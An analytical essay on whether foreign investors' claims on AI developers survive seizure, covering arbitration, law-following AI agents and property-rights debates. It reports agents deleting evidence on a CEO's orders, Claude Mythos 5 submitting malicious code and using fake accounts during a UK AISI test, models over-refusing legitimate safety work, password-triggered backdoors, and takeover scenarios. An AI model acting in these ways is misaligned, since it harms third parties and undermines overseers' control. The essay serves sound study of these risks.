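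Unlike mines, AI developers constantly need new money. Their chips soon become outdated, and each generation of models has tended to cost more than the last, so a developer that cheated its investors this year would have trouble raising money next year. This need for money protects investors, but the protection could end suddenly. The table shows a hypothetical developer whose investment needs double every year while its profits triple.

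| Year | Investment needed | Profit available | Needed from outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $60 billion | $140 billion |
| 3 | $400 billion | $180 billion | $220 billion |
| 4 | $800 billion | $540 billion | $260 billion |
| 5 | $1,600 billion | $1,620 billion | $0 |

The investors' bargaining power peaks in year 4 and is gone in year 5. They might feel safest just before they lose it. They would do better to demand vetoes, free additional shares or assets abroad while the developer still needs their money, although the founders and the host state would also anticipate the investors' loss of power in year 5.

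Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, tested Vernon's idea in 1987 and found little sign of it in manufacturing, where foreign companies kept bringing in new technology that the host country wanted. In AI, the developer and the host state already have the technology, and most foreign investors bring only money. Countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose chip industries the developer can't yet replace, are exceptions and could keep their leverage after the developer no longer needed their money.

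The need for capital also protects a rival's shares less than an ally's, because Norwegian and Japanese funds might keep investing even if Congress cancelled Chinese-held shares.

### What arbitration can recover

Investors who distrust a country's courts can sometimes use an investment treaty, which lets them take the government to an international tribunal. The tribunal can order the government to pay compensation, but it cannot enforce the order itself.

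- Ecuador seized an oil field from the American company Occidental in 2006. A tribunal awarded $1.77 billion in 2012, a later panel cut this to about $1 billion, and Ecuador paid in 2016.
- Venezuela cancelled the Canadian company Crystallex's contract for a gold mine, and a tribunal awarded $1.2 billion in 2016. Venezuela paid only part of it, so Crystallex pursued the Venezuelan state's shares in the parent of Citgo, an American oil refiner. In November 2025 a Delaware judge approved a $5.9 billion sale of those shares to pay several creditors, but the buyer still needed a licence from the US Treasury.
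- Russia bankrupted the oil company Yukos with enormous tax bills, and its main assets passed to state companies. A tribunal awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion in 2014. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025, but the shareholders appear to have collected very little.

Awards are easiest to collect from a government that wants to keep borrowing abroad or owns commercial property in a country whose courts will seize it. The United States owns plenty of property abroad, but much of it is diplomatic or military and so immune from seizure, and American companies' factories don't belong to the government. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the award.

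Compensation for seized shares may also be too small. Treaties usually require a government to pay the market value just before the seizure. If a fund's shares were worth $10 billion and the government knew of a secret breakthrough that would soon make them worth $100 billion, it could seize them early and pay only $10 billion. The Yukos tribunal let the shareholders choose between the value at the time of the seizure and at the time of the award, because the seizure was unlawful. That rule would help the fund if the tribunal hearing its case applied it and the fund could prove how much the company had grown.

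No treaty deals with AI shares in particular, and ordinary investment treaties protect few of the likely holders. The United States has about 40 bilateral investment treaties, mostly with smaller economies, and none with China, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Norway or Japan. Its trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea also let investors bring claims. Two sovereign wealth funds, Singapore's and Qatar's, bought into Anthropic in 2025. If Congress cancelled their shares, only Singapore's could go to a tribunal. A global fund might be better protected with headquarters in Rwanda, which has an investment treaty with the United States, than in Kenya, which doesn't, but it would probably need to do real business in Rwanda.

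Even for covered investors, the treaties exclude most tax disputes and let each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Under the agreement with South Korea, if either government invokes the security exception in a case, the tribunal must find that it applies. The United States already treats advanced AI as a security matter, so it could probably defeat a Korean fund's claim by invoking the exception. Bostrom hopes for a treaty that would protect AI shares. Such a treaty would have to narrow the exception, and the United States would be giving up the power it is most likely to want.

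## AI systems built to obey the law as a safeguard for owners

Courts and arbitrators usually step in after someone has taken a share or emptied it of value. A safeguard could work earlier if the AI systems that do a company's work refused to carry out illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building AI agents this way. (O'Keefe also worked on the Windfall Clause.)

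### Loyalty within the law

An AI agent here means a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when this suits its principal. If a chief executive could gain $10 billion by stealing shares, with a 20% chance of a $30 billion penalty, the expected penalty would be only $6 billion, so a henchman would steal the shares. It might still obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

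AI henchmen, agents willing to break the law for their principal, could be better accomplices than people. They have no reason to betray their principal for a lighter sentence, and the principal can erase their memory. They might also hide a crime from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want such agents, because every legal limit on an agent also limits what its user can get from it.

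Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some worried that it would draw attention away from the developers. Others thought a fair hearing would require giving agents at least some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal.

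O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own ethics because elected legislatures make it, much of it is written down and courts can settle disputes about it. A reader of an early version, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, objected online that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This is less reassuring for a foreign shareholder, because most people in the host state might prefer to take the shares, and an AI that followed their preferences would help them. A law-following AI would protect the shares for as long as the law did.

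### The people whose help a seizure needs

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and workers can make a coup less profitable by resisting it. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this dependence on many imperfectly loyal people as an important protection against tyranny. AI systems willing to break the law for such a leader would weaken that protection.

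AI systems would also escape the penalties that deter people. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but an AI warden isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, so if the state is also immune, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. This is why they argue most strongly for requiring law-following agents in government. They are unsure when the law should require private companies to use them.

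Owners need protection from both governments and dishonest chief executives. A government that wanted to seize a developer would need people to freeze accounts, change registers and operate data centres, and a dishonest chief executive would need lawyers, accountants and engineers. Voiding an owner's claim is difficult partly because these people might refuse to help. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who replaces the usual start-up team with AI agents that nobody oversees. In such a company, only the agents could refuse to help the founder void an owner's claim.

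Replacing many people with copies of one AI model also removes their independent judgment. Suppose a theft needs six employees, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising the crime and refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. Six copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance might be little better than 30%. But if the model reliably recognises the crime, all six copies will refuse.

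### A chief executive tries to empty the company

In a hypothetical case, foreign funds own 30% of a Delaware AI developer and its chief executive owns 40%. She orders the company's AI agents to move its best model to a shell company that she alone owns, and then to get rid of the funds' shares.

Each AI agent must first recognise that it works for the company, not for the boss. O'Keefe and colleagues note that even directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally make a company break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of their proposal, highlights their point that the law of agency has always assumed that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An order from the boss therefore does not excuse an agent that breaks the law.

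| Order | What the agent must recognise | Law it consults | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a shell company | This is legal by itself | Delaware company law | Obey and keep a record |
| Copy the weights to the shell company's servers | The company owns the weights, she would gain personally and the board hasn't approved | Trade-secret law, Delaware law on conflicts of interest, and export controls if the servers are abroad | Refuse and tell the other directors |
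| License the model back to the company at a high price | She is on both sides of the deal | Delaware law on conflicts of interest | Wait for independent directors to review it |
| Issue her new shares for nothing | The board has to authorise new shares and set the payment | Company charter and Delaware law | Refuse |
| Delete the funds from the share register | The shares are the funds' property | Delaware law on share transfers and mergers | Refuse and tell the funds' representatives, if the rules allow |
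| Write false board minutes and delete her messages | She is hiding evidence | Laws on fraud and obstruction of justice | Refuse, preserve the messages and report her |

The agent has to refuse at the second step because a court can't make a copied model secret again, whereas it can restore a deleted shareholder. If the weights are nearly everything the company owns, Delaware law also requires a shareholder vote to sell them. With 40% of the votes, the chief executive would need other shareholders' support. If she had enough votes, she might lawfully force the funds out through a merger, and a law-following agent would help her do it, though the funds could then ask a court to set a fair price.

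She could try to hide the plan by splitting it among several agents. One registers the shell company, another makes a "backup" on a rented server, and a third changes the server's owner a week later. Each task looks ordinary, so at least one agent has to see all of them to detect the plan. She could also repeat a request until an agent agrees. If an agent refuses 99% of the time, forgets each conversation and judges each request independently, 500 attempts give her a 99% chance of at least one success. A human accountant would remember the first request and might warn colleagues.

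The core of the proposal is that AI agents refuse illegal orders, and whether they also report them is a further design choice. Agents that report too readily could make the warnings useless. If they handle a million orders a year and wrongly report 0.1% of them, the directors receive 1,000 false alarms and may overlook a real one. The reports also have to reach the directors through a channel that the chief executive can't close.

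### Uncertain, conflicting and changing laws

Even a perfectly obedient agent sometimes has to guess what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The agent couldn't base its prediction on someone bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon, since none of these would make the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues are also open to letting agents take some legal risk, so somebody would have to set a limit. If agents refused anything with more than a 5% chance of being illegal, they would block many ordinary business deals. If the limit were 50%, a chief executive could get agents to carry out her plan by commissioning a legal opinion that put its risk at 45%.

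The developer would also face choices that look technical but determine who wins. Lawfare discusses whether agents should read laws literally or according to their purpose, and how they should treat rules that divide money between companies and consumers. If every agent followed the latest court ruling, one judge could change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes that could have this effect to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

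When two countries' laws conflict, law-following agents could work against each other. In the Nexperia dispute, an Amsterdam court took away most of Wingtech's votes, and Wingtech asked a Chinese court to restore its control. If the Chinese court agreed, agents running Nexperia's Dutch offices and agents running its Chinese factories could carry out opposite orders while each obeying local law. A foreign owner of an American developer would mostly depend on agents that followed American law.

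The host state can also change the law before it acts. If Congress cancelled all Chinese-owned shares in AI companies, agents that had refused to delete those shareholders might then do it. An agent could predict that a court would order compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but the shareholders could still lose their shares. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind government officials. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring agents to refuse some of those interpretations would intrude on the president's authority. Some of these legal questions never reach a court, so an agent would have no ruling to predict.

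Law-following agents would still help the shareholders by forcing the government to act openly. Congress would have to debate and pass a law, which would give the shareholders time to sell, lobby or ask their own governments to retaliate. With AI henchmen willing to break the law, officials could transfer the shares overnight. But agents that obeyed only the law would not refuse lawful orders on moral grounds, as human officials sometimes do, so they might carry out a valid law with less resistance. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law should be the only limit on AI, and they leave room for agents to reason about morality as well.

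### Lawful orders that ruin an owner

A board can lawfully withhold dividends for years, and a law-following agent would draft the resolution. AI could also make some lawful ways of keeping money from owners much more powerful. Suppose the company's rules require board approval for contracts above $1 million. An agent could sign 5,000 contracts worth $900,000 each and send $4.5 billion to friendly suppliers. Each contract might be legal by itself, and human staff would have taken months to negotiate them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI.

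Some participants at the Cambridge workshop favoured fiduciary duties, under which an agent would owe loyalty to a broad group, possibly including the public, and would have to balance their interests. This could protect minority shareholders from orders that are legal but ruinous, because the agent would have to consider them before it signed anything. But it would also give the agent more discretion. A fund could check fairly easily whether an agent had obeyed a rule against issuing free shares, but it would have more trouble proving that the agent had given the fund's interests too little weight.

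Very strict obedience causes problems too. People often object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and automated systems can enforce rules that officials rarely apply. An AI agent might block a fund's dividend because the fund's name resembled one on a sanctions list, a mistake that a human clerk would have cleared up with a phone call.

### The person who can rewrite the rules

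A chief executive whose AI agents refuse to help her can order engineers to retrain them. Retraining them might take only a handful of people, whereas more than 700 of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023.

AI companies' own specifications leave the companies in charge. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. It wants models to follow a chain of command, consisting of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. OpenAI justifies this approach by appealing to respect for human autonomy. The approach also has a clear advantage for owners, because a model with its own idea of the common good might decide that someone else deserved their shares. But it puts OpenAI at the top of the chain, which is a problem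 for owners if OpenAI is the one that wants to break its promises.

An earlier revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to actively break the law, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, while the version before it had told them not to "promote, facilitate or engage" in illegal activity. An agent that drafts a misleading letter for a fraudulent chief executive might comply with the new wording but not the old. Mowshowitz adds that the revision moved all the rules inside the chain of command, so whoever controls its highest level can change the others. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) aims, among other things, to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That is sensible for a business, but by itself it gives a model much the same reason to obey the law as a henchman has. OpenAI reorganised the document again in October 2026. If a developer could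 amend its rules alone, it could also weaken a rule against helping anyone to seize power illegitimately.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore put duties into law, where a developer can't amend them. Legislators could impose these duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. If it were illegal to retrain a law-following agent as a henchman, agents that still followed the law would refuse to help. The chief executive would then need human engineers willing to commit a crime, or a henchman from somewhere else. Chips could also block agents that lack a certificate. Like the locks described earlier, certification would protect foreign owners only if the host state couldn't certify its own henchmen.

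### How well current agents obey the law

AI systems' ignorance of the law is becoming less of an obstacle to making them obey it, though knowing the law doesn't guarantee that they will. Lawfare reports that when researchers gave law school exams to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2022, its best grade was a B. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model received several A+ grades.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests a situation close to the last row of the table. A chief executive tells an AI agent to delete an employee's messages, which contain evidence of fraud and of violence against that employee. Some agents refused, and one reasoned that it should report the matter to the authorities. Others recognised the crimes and deleted the evidence anyway. One of these, acting as a henchman, explained that it had to obey to protect the firm's profits and shield it from criminal liability.

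Agents also need to notice legal problems that nobody mentions, as they would need to if the chief executive merely asked for a backup. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) test this with harmless-looking requests that an agent can complete either legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. They compare the agent's actions with a checklist based on European Union law, and also test whether giving the agent the relevant legal text and telling it to comply helps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a similar test based on American law, found that agents tend to prioritize finishing the task over staying within legal limits.

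The most serious recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its incident report, as quoted by the programmer Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes such behaviour to the company's model Claude Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 attacked the software supply chain by submitting malicious code to a real project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm.

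AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would be less likely to see this behaviour. But a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's judgment. When the researchers replayed the situation in simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. An agent in the shareholder case could make the same mistake by deciding that the shell company and the foreign funds were fictional.

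These results suggest that training can teach a model to give the right answer about harm without making it act on that answer during a long task. O'Keefe and colleagues had already warned that existing training methods often fail in frontier models and give no strong guarantee for more advanced ones. Newer models behaved better in the AISI scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may explain the improvement, or the models may have detected the test.

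There is also some reassuring evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It found four, and no others as serious. All four came from tests in which Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, but some of those models often refused legitimate safety work. A company whose agents refused too many lawful orders would have a strong reason to loosen their restrictions.

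### What a foreign owner could check

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, argues that a government should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them government power. A foreign fund would want similar proof about the agents working inside a developer, but it would have less access to them than the developer or the host state has.

The fund could ask to run its own tests. If an agent passed 3,000 independent tests without breaking the law, the fund could be 95% confident that the agent would break it in fewer than about 0.1% of similar situations. At that rate, agents that made a million such decisions a year could still break the law up to 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, an assumption on which AISI and Anthropic disagree.

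Tests are even less useful against a developer that wants to cheat, because it could train a model to obey the law unless an order contained a secret password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, so a fund that tried a million a day would need more than 570 years to test them all. To find the exception another way, the fund's engineers would need to inspect the training data, the code and the model's internal workings, and know that they had seen everything.

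The developer could then use a different model, so the fund would need the same fingerprint checks and advance notice as a claim-holder with a veto. These would have to cover models the developer uses only internally, since those would move the money and weights. A poorer country probably couldn't afford such a team. It might rely on a body like AISI, but then it would be trusting the British government, which has its own interests and is a close American ally.

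Other countries could enforce part of the system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving AI agents digital identities that record whether they have passed tests of obedience to the law. Government AI agents would refuse to deal with uncertified ones, and foreign banks could adopt the same rule. A bank in Zurich could then reject a transfer of the fund's money from an agent without a valid certificate, even if no American court had acted. However, the bank could block only the business that passed through it, and the chief executive could copy the weights without using a bank.

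## Whether property rights survive a large gap in capability

AI agents that obey the law protect an owner only while the law protects property. Researchers and bloggers disagree about whether the law would still do so if one state, company or AI system became far more capable than everyone else.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets out the argument that if property rights last, today's holdings could decide who is rich forever. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get richer by working. Everyone also gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns the same return. A country with 0.1% of the world's wealth would keep 0.1% of a much larger total, and a country with none would have no way to earn any. If property rights don't last, the shares that countries buy now may be worth nothing.

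### Owners who fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, gives one of the most detailed arguments that property rights would last. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because the seizure would frighten every other owner. People who feared being next would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

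Assadi's main evidence is "war communism", the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast episode in which Daniel Filan interviews him, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, and the Bolsheviks were taking land and factories from people whose work the economy needed. Seizing shares from owners who do no work might do much less economic damage.

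Filan presses this point. Assadi imagines a future in which AI systems do all the work and people live on what they own. The AI systems could agree to protect every owner who still works and take everything from those who don't. Assadi replies that each AI system will become obsolete when better ones appear, and will then have to live on its savings. It therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that lets those who work take the property of those who don't. The very best systems might never expect to become obsolete, but they would still employ weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher wages.

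Suppose the best AI systems do 60% of the world's work, weaker ones do 40%, and people do none but receive 5% of all income. If taking that 5% made the weaker systems work a quarter less, total output would fall by 10%, twice the amount seized. If they worked only a tenth less, output would fall by 4%, so the seizure could be profitable. Filan adds that the best systems could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always suit simple jobs better.

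The argument also assumes that nobody acts rashly. Filan suggests that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize property, and that once one had tried, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent systems, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. Assadi hopes the other systems would stop such an attempt in order to protect their own property.

When a government takes some owners' property, other owners are least afraid of being next if they can see that they are safe. If Congress cancelled only Chinese-held shares, for example, allied countries' funds might not expect to lose theirs.

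### Giving AI systems property of their own

Assadi's argument requires AI systems to be owners themselves, though he doesn't think current models qualify. He would give systems with consistent, lasting goals the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and hold property. An AI system with savings would then lose something if it overthrew the legal order. Developers would also have to train systems that wanted to repay the cost of creating them, which would reward progress on alignment (making AI systems want what people intend). Filan objects that a developer who can train a model to hand over its wages can probably train it to do anything else, so the property rights add little. Assadi answers that later generations of AI may drift away from the aims of the first.

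Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have legal rights, but they expect the systems to keep the peace because of what the systems gain from trading with people, whom they might pay to maintain data centres, for example. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Assadi's version relies on AI systems' fear for their own property, so it doesn't need this trade.

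*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its own weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. These rights would protect AI systems from each other as well as from people. They would also take a developer's most valuable asset away from its shareholders. If a developer's models owned themselves, a fund with a 10% stake in the developer would have a claim on the buildings and on whatever the models chose to pay back. Assadi suggests a compromise in which the developer keeps a partial stake in each AI system it creates.

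Property may not be the only protection for people with little economic power. Trammell and Ho explain why rich societies keep supporting such people. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that punish him, and each of them pays partly because he would also be punished if he refused. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset such an arrangement. Pensioners also have advantages that a foreign fund lacks, since they vote and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners.

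### Shares and the people who direct the AI

In his January 2026 essay *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues against the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while somebody powerful enforces them. A chief executive who had an AI far more capable than any person, and loyal only to him, would probably not resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. A superintelligence with its own goals would have even less reason to respect the board's legal rights.

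Lermen also replies to Assadi that many AI systems might respect each other's property because they would lose more by fighting, but people wouldn't be parties to the agreement. Even if the systems nominally respected human contracts, they could persuade people to sign everything away. An AI that cared about humanity might still see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. This last possibility would be bad for large shareholders but might be very good for poorer countries.

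Alexander, replying under the essay, agreed that it isn't obvious property rights would survive, but defended their survival as one plausible outcome. He expects that a well-behaved AI would follow a written specification telling it to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. He argued that a chief executive who secretly wanted personal control would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent. The new team would then need months to retrain the company's models without anyone alerting the government, and the company would need a lead over every other company and country combined. He added that the people running AI companies and governments would be rich, so they would want money to keep its value.

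Other commenters thought that this made the problem too easy. A whole company could turn its AI against the rest of the world without secretly plotting against its own staff. A small committee overseeing the AI could also replace shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists once displaced landed aristocrats. Alexander answered that such a committee would include existing business and government leaders, who might keep money for the same reasons they keep it now. Lermen doubted that a specification written for chatbots would control a superintelligence at all. During the British test, Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks that it often identified as harmful when asked directly, which gives that doubt some support.

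Alexander makes a good case that one person would struggle to seize control in secret. That is less reassuring for foreign claim-holders, because a committee could openly cancel everyone's shares except its own members' while keeping money and markets in place.

### A model of when the stronger side shares

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the disagreement as a bargaining game in which humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. Humanity's payoff from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humanity had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so its payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, humanity needs only 10% of the resources to be as well off as before.

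The AI gets the rest. Its output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people receive enough to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. If they receive less, its output falls to a fraction θ of κ(1 − x). θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them). The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its output and the human payoff, and the weight on the human payoff, α, is its alignment.

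Suppose α is 0, so the AI doesn't care about people. It will then give up resources only to keep their cooperation or to avoid a fight. Let γ be the damage people could do in a fight, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Mohseni's main theorem implies that the AI will accept a division that leaves people better off than before AI only if the share they need to be as well off as before is less than 1 − θ + γ. The table assumes that this share is 10% and that 2% is enough to keep people working.

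| Situation | θ | γ | Most the AI would give up | Could people be better off than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs people for half its output | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| It needs them for 5% of its output | 0.95 | 0 | 5% | No |
| The same, but people could destroy 8% of its output | 0.95 | 0.08 | 13% | Yes |
| It doesn't need people, who could destroy 8% | 1 | 0.08 | 8% | No |
| It doesn't need people, who could destroy 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 15% | Yes |

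Capability affects the condition only indirectly, because a more capable AI will probably need people less and have less to fear from them. If people can destroy 80 units of output, γ falls from 8% to 0.8% as the AI's output grows from 1,000 units to 10,000. A fixed penalty for voiding a claim fails for the same reason.

A "yes" in the table means only that a good deal is possible. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer people no more than it must. In the first row, it could offer just the 2% needed to keep them working. Their payoff would then be 0.18, less than a third of what they had before AI, and they would accept it if a breakdown in talks would leave them with even less.

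Once the AI is fully independent and people can't harm it, only its alignment protects them. If the AI has all the bargaining power, α must exceed κ/(κ + s/e), where e is about 2.72. When s is 10, this threshold is about 96% for a κ of 100 and 99.96% for a κ of 10,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the threshold approaches perfect alignment if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's. If s instead grows in step with κ, starting from 10 and 100, the threshold stays at about 96%. Mohseni accepts that an AI whose goals could be satisfied would need less alignment, and that one able to get what it wants elsewhere might leave people alone.

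The model also applies to Assadi's hope that AI systems would police each other. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people and cheats leave nothing, so cheats grow faster. If monitors catch half the cheats and confiscate 40% of what they have, the average penalty is 20%, which is enough to make cheating die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, some of them will be cheats too. In this example, cheats take over once they make up more than half the population.

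### From AI systems to states and companies

If AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the second player, and α becomes their concern for everyone else. Much of the model then applies to a leading state, which has a selfish reason to honour other countries' claims while it needs something from them or fears what they could do. It pays well only for things it can't get elsewhere. If the Netherlands alone can supply an essential machine, it can ask for a high price, but two countries offering identical data-centre sites will underbid each other. Dutch bargaining power protects the Dutch, but it helps Kenya only if the Netherlands chooses to use it on Kenya's behalf.

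Parts of the model don't carry over to governments. The main theorem treats the stronger side as a single player, but a government is made up of officials, judges and voters who disagree. The theorem also leaves out other owners' fear that their property will be taken next, unless the resulting loss of work and investment counts as part of γ. Political leaders may also be easier to satisfy than an AI that always wants more, although a state that fears its rivals may never feel it has enough.

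The largest difference is that Mohseni judges success by whether people end up better off than they were before AI. A country that owned 10% of a $100 trillion industry but received only 0.1% of it could be much richer than before and still have lost 99% of its claim.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) finds that even a selfish and much stronger AI might not take everything. If people can move between rival AI systems, an AI that steals too much drives them away and loses future income. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI takes some of what they make and leaves the rest. Shareholders, such as a fund that owns 10% of a developer, can't make this threat because they have no output of their own to withhold.

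### Conquests as evidence

Both sides cite history. Lermen asks why the Spanish would have left the Aztecs their gold when they had the power to take it. Assadi points out that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and that some Indian royal houses kept theirs throughout British rule. Conquerors often found it easier to govern through existing elites. These examples suggest that a few owners may keep their property if they are useful to those in power, but they give little reason to expect the same for a fund that isn't.

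Tasmania is the hardest case for Assadi, who accepts it as the clearest example of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Some Tasmanians today are descended from the Aboriginal inhabitants. Assadi argues that AI would be different because in Tasmania the technological gap was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. But the settlers shared one among themselves, and they could respect each other's titles while ignoring the Tasmanians'. Lermen expects AI systems to do the same, respecting each other's property but not humans'.

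The Cherokees make a better comparison for a foreign shareholder, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and an American style of government. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. He may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land. Even Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which Assadi prefers, would have pressed tribes to sell most of their land.

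Assadi also notes that Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach, although it is far better organised. But the police and courts are more powerful than either, and a foreign fund facing the American government has no equivalent protector.

### How long leads last

Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of research at the think tank RAND, gives Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. But according to the summary, countries with similar models may still end up with very different incomes.

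*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leading bloc and a follower. Better AI leads to wider use, which helps improve the AI further and brings in income that pays for more chips. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the gap. Across 4,000 simulations, the lead tended to fade in about 21%. In 51%, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, and in the remaining 28% the gap widened more slowly.

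Sytsma tested a very wide range of assumptions, so these percentages aren't forecasts. About five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a technological lead compounds, for example because better AI speeds up AI research. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether AI research accelerates itself. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5–10%, partly because developers couldn't build new chips fast enough to keep up. He acknowledges that the underlying estimates are very noisy.

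Sytsma simulates a follower that acts only once the leader is five times richer. In the simulations that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap, strong measures against the leader's research and hardware prevent that gap 93% of the time if the lead isn't self-reinforcing, but only 12% of the time if it is. A claim-holder that waits for proof of the leader's dominance may therefore lose its bargaining power before making any demands.

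### Three sizes of lead

If the lead is modest, rivals are close behind and the leader still needs foreign customers, investors and suppliers. Assadi's argument is strongest in this case, because many owners of similar power would suffer if property became insecure. AI shares would be roughly as safe as other foreign investments today, though governments could still freeze them or force their sale.

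A large lead has different consequences if rivals can still do serious harm. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance doesn't guarantee the power to coerce others, and a country a hundredth as rich as the leader could still have nuclear weapons. But China wouldn't start a nuclear war over unpaid dividends, so its weapons would deter conquest better than they would protect its shares. The leader could also cut a claim so gradually that no single cut was worth fighting over. If it cut a 10% claim by a twentieth of its remaining size each year, the claim would be down to 3.6% after 20 years. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an essential product would have to hope that the leader considered their claims too small to bother cancelling.

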